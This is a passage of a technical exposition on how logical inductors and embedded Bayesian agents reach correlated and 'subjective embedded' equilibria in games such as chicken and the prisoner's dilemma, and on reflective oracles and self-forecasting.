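The argument that no trader within the time limit can exploit this market is similar to the original one. But the new bets can reproduce an ordinary trade only if that trade risks at most $1 a day, however the sentences turn out. The original proofs about conditional prices and prompt feedback use trades that can risk more than this. It is only a conjecture that smaller trades would be enough, so the rebuilt market may lack some of a logical inductor's properties.

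### Nash and correlated equilibria

Players who use a reflective oracle choose independently, because the oracle's answers are independent. Logical inductors that play each other day after day can fall into a shared pattern, and the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. Take the game of chicken with these payoffs, where the first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's:

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
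|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver independently swerves with probability one third, so they crash in four out of nine games and each gets an average payoff of about 1.33.

Now suppose a traffic light tells one driver to go straight and the other to swerve, and gives each driver the right of way half the time. A driver told to swerve expects the other to go straight, so she gets 1 by obeying and 0 by disobeying. A driver told to go straight gets 4 by obeying and 2 by disobeying. So both drivers obey, and each averages 2.5.

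This is a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over combinations of acts in which no player can gain by deviating from the act she is told to take, given what she can infer from it about the others. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false. If two drivers each went straight half the time independently, they would crash in a quarter of their games, while drivers who follow the light never crash.

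### Inductors that play each other

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers logical inductors that play the same game every day. Each chooses the action with the highest expected utility at its own market's prices, except when it explores, which it does less and less often. The post adapts a 1997 proof about players whose forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

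The proof groups the days according to the inductor's forecast of the others' moves. The groups overlap slightly, because traders can't use sharp boundaries. Within each group, the forecasts match the actual frequencies in the long run. In the game of chicken, going straight is A's best act whenever B swerves with probability at least one third. Suppose that on half the days A goes straight, it forecasts a 40% chance that B will swerve, and on the other half it forecasts 90%. B then swerves on about 65% of all these days. Going straight is still A's best act at that frequency, because an act that is best under each of several forecasts is also best under their average. The same is true for every player and every act that the player takes often enough, as a correlated equilibrium requires.

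The post shows that any distribution the frequencies keep returning to is a correlated equilibrium, provided that no inductor's own move affects its forecast of the others' moves. This condition fails against the much stronger matching pennies opponent described earlier, and it fails for exact copies, since each copy's move reveals the other's. A reader asked whether anyone could prove that the condition holds in some non-trivial case, and the post has no such proof. It also doesn't show that the frequencies converge.

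The post also describes how inductors might arrive at something like the traffic light in the game of chicken. Suppose inductor A has a rich trader that bets on even days that swerving would bring A nothing, and B has a similar trader on odd days. A goes straight on even days, so the bets are void. B's traders learn the pattern, and B swerves on those days. On odd days, the roles are reversed. The pattern probably survives even if the two traders lose their money, because an inductor that explores by going straight on the other's day crashes. By then, swerving on its own day really is worse too, with a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

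In the long run, each inductor goes straight on half the days while the other swerves. This is a correlated equilibrium of the single game but not a Nash equilibrium of it, though by the classical folk theorem it is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. The post calls this example contrived and doesn't prove that inductors would behave this way. But it suggests that the rich trader from the 5-and-10 problem can sometimes help, since each inductor earns nearly twice as much here as in the third Nash equilibrium.

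### Agents that forecast the whole universe

The correlated-equilibrium proof excludes players whose own moves are evidence about the others' moves. Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, study such players. Their agents consider many possible "universes", each a rule that generates the whole history, including the agent's own acts as well as its observations. The agent updates its probabilities for the universes by Bayes' rule after every act and every observation, so its own act can change what it expects other agents to do.

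Suppose two such agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent initially assigns a 10% probability to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats it as an independent draw from a list of strategies. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff exactly when the probability of a copy is above one half.

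Suppose half of the strategies on the list, by weight, would defect in the first round, a quarter in the first two, and so on, halving each time for the first few rounds. Both agents start by defecting. After four rounds of this, the other agent is a copy with probability

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16) = 64%.

From the fifth round on, both agents cooperate. But if strategies that always defect against a defector have a total weight of at least one ninth, repeated defection never becomes surprising enough, and the agents defect forever. So whether they cooperate depends on their initial probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high initial probability that the other agent is a copy, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents.

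Mutual cooperation can't be a correlated equilibrium in this game, since a player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent chooses the best action according to its own beliefs, and its beliefs about what actually happens are correct. They prove that in repeated games where the players see every move, their agents come to play an approximate equilibrium of this kind. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent starts by giving positive probability to the universe it lives in. If all the agents also start with the same probabilities, their play approaches a stricter equilibrium, in which they share one account of how the others' actions depend on one's own.

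The guarantee is much weaker if the agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards. Any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any act other than the one its policy prescribes would be a catastrophe. This is the 5-and-10 problem, which here arises without a market.

### What the self-forecast is for

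An agent that can plan its entire future doesn't need to forecast its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues also study an agent that needs less computation. It compares only its options for the next action and assumes that it will then behave as it forecasts. As the agent learns that it keeps picking the better action, its forecasts include these better choices. Looking one step ahead then amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. This leads to nearly optimal planning only under an extra condition, which fails for the standard initial probabilities that give simpler universes more weight. An agent that plans further ahead as time goes on doesn't need this condition.

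The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. An agent that considers every computable universe isn't computable, so the universes it considers don't include any that contain it. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a "reflective universal inductor", a weighted average of the forecasts of all programs of a certain kind. These programs may query an oracle about the average itself, such as whether it gives a probability greater than p that the next bit is 1. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists, where the oracle may again answer randomly if the probability equals p.

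A reflective oracle also solves the problem, and it lets agents have different initial probabilities and plan without limit. However, it makes arbitrary choices about programs that never stop, and these choices affect the forecasts. The new inductor leaves such programs out of its forecasts, but it requires all agents to share initial probabilities. It also limits how many queries each agent can make per act, so each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

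The new inductor's programs can consult the average that they belong to, much as the traders in a logical inductor can use the market's prices in their formulas. But each program has to forecast the entire history, while a trader can profit from a single pattern. Unlike a logical inductor, the new inductor is uncertain only about which universe it is in, because its oracle supplies the probabilities that a logical inductor has to learn from the results of computations.

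With the oracle's help, if the true universe starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the new inductor's total expected error over all time is at most about 10 bits, including its errors about its own actions. No logical inductor can guarantee such a limit, but a computer can run a logical inductor without an oracle.
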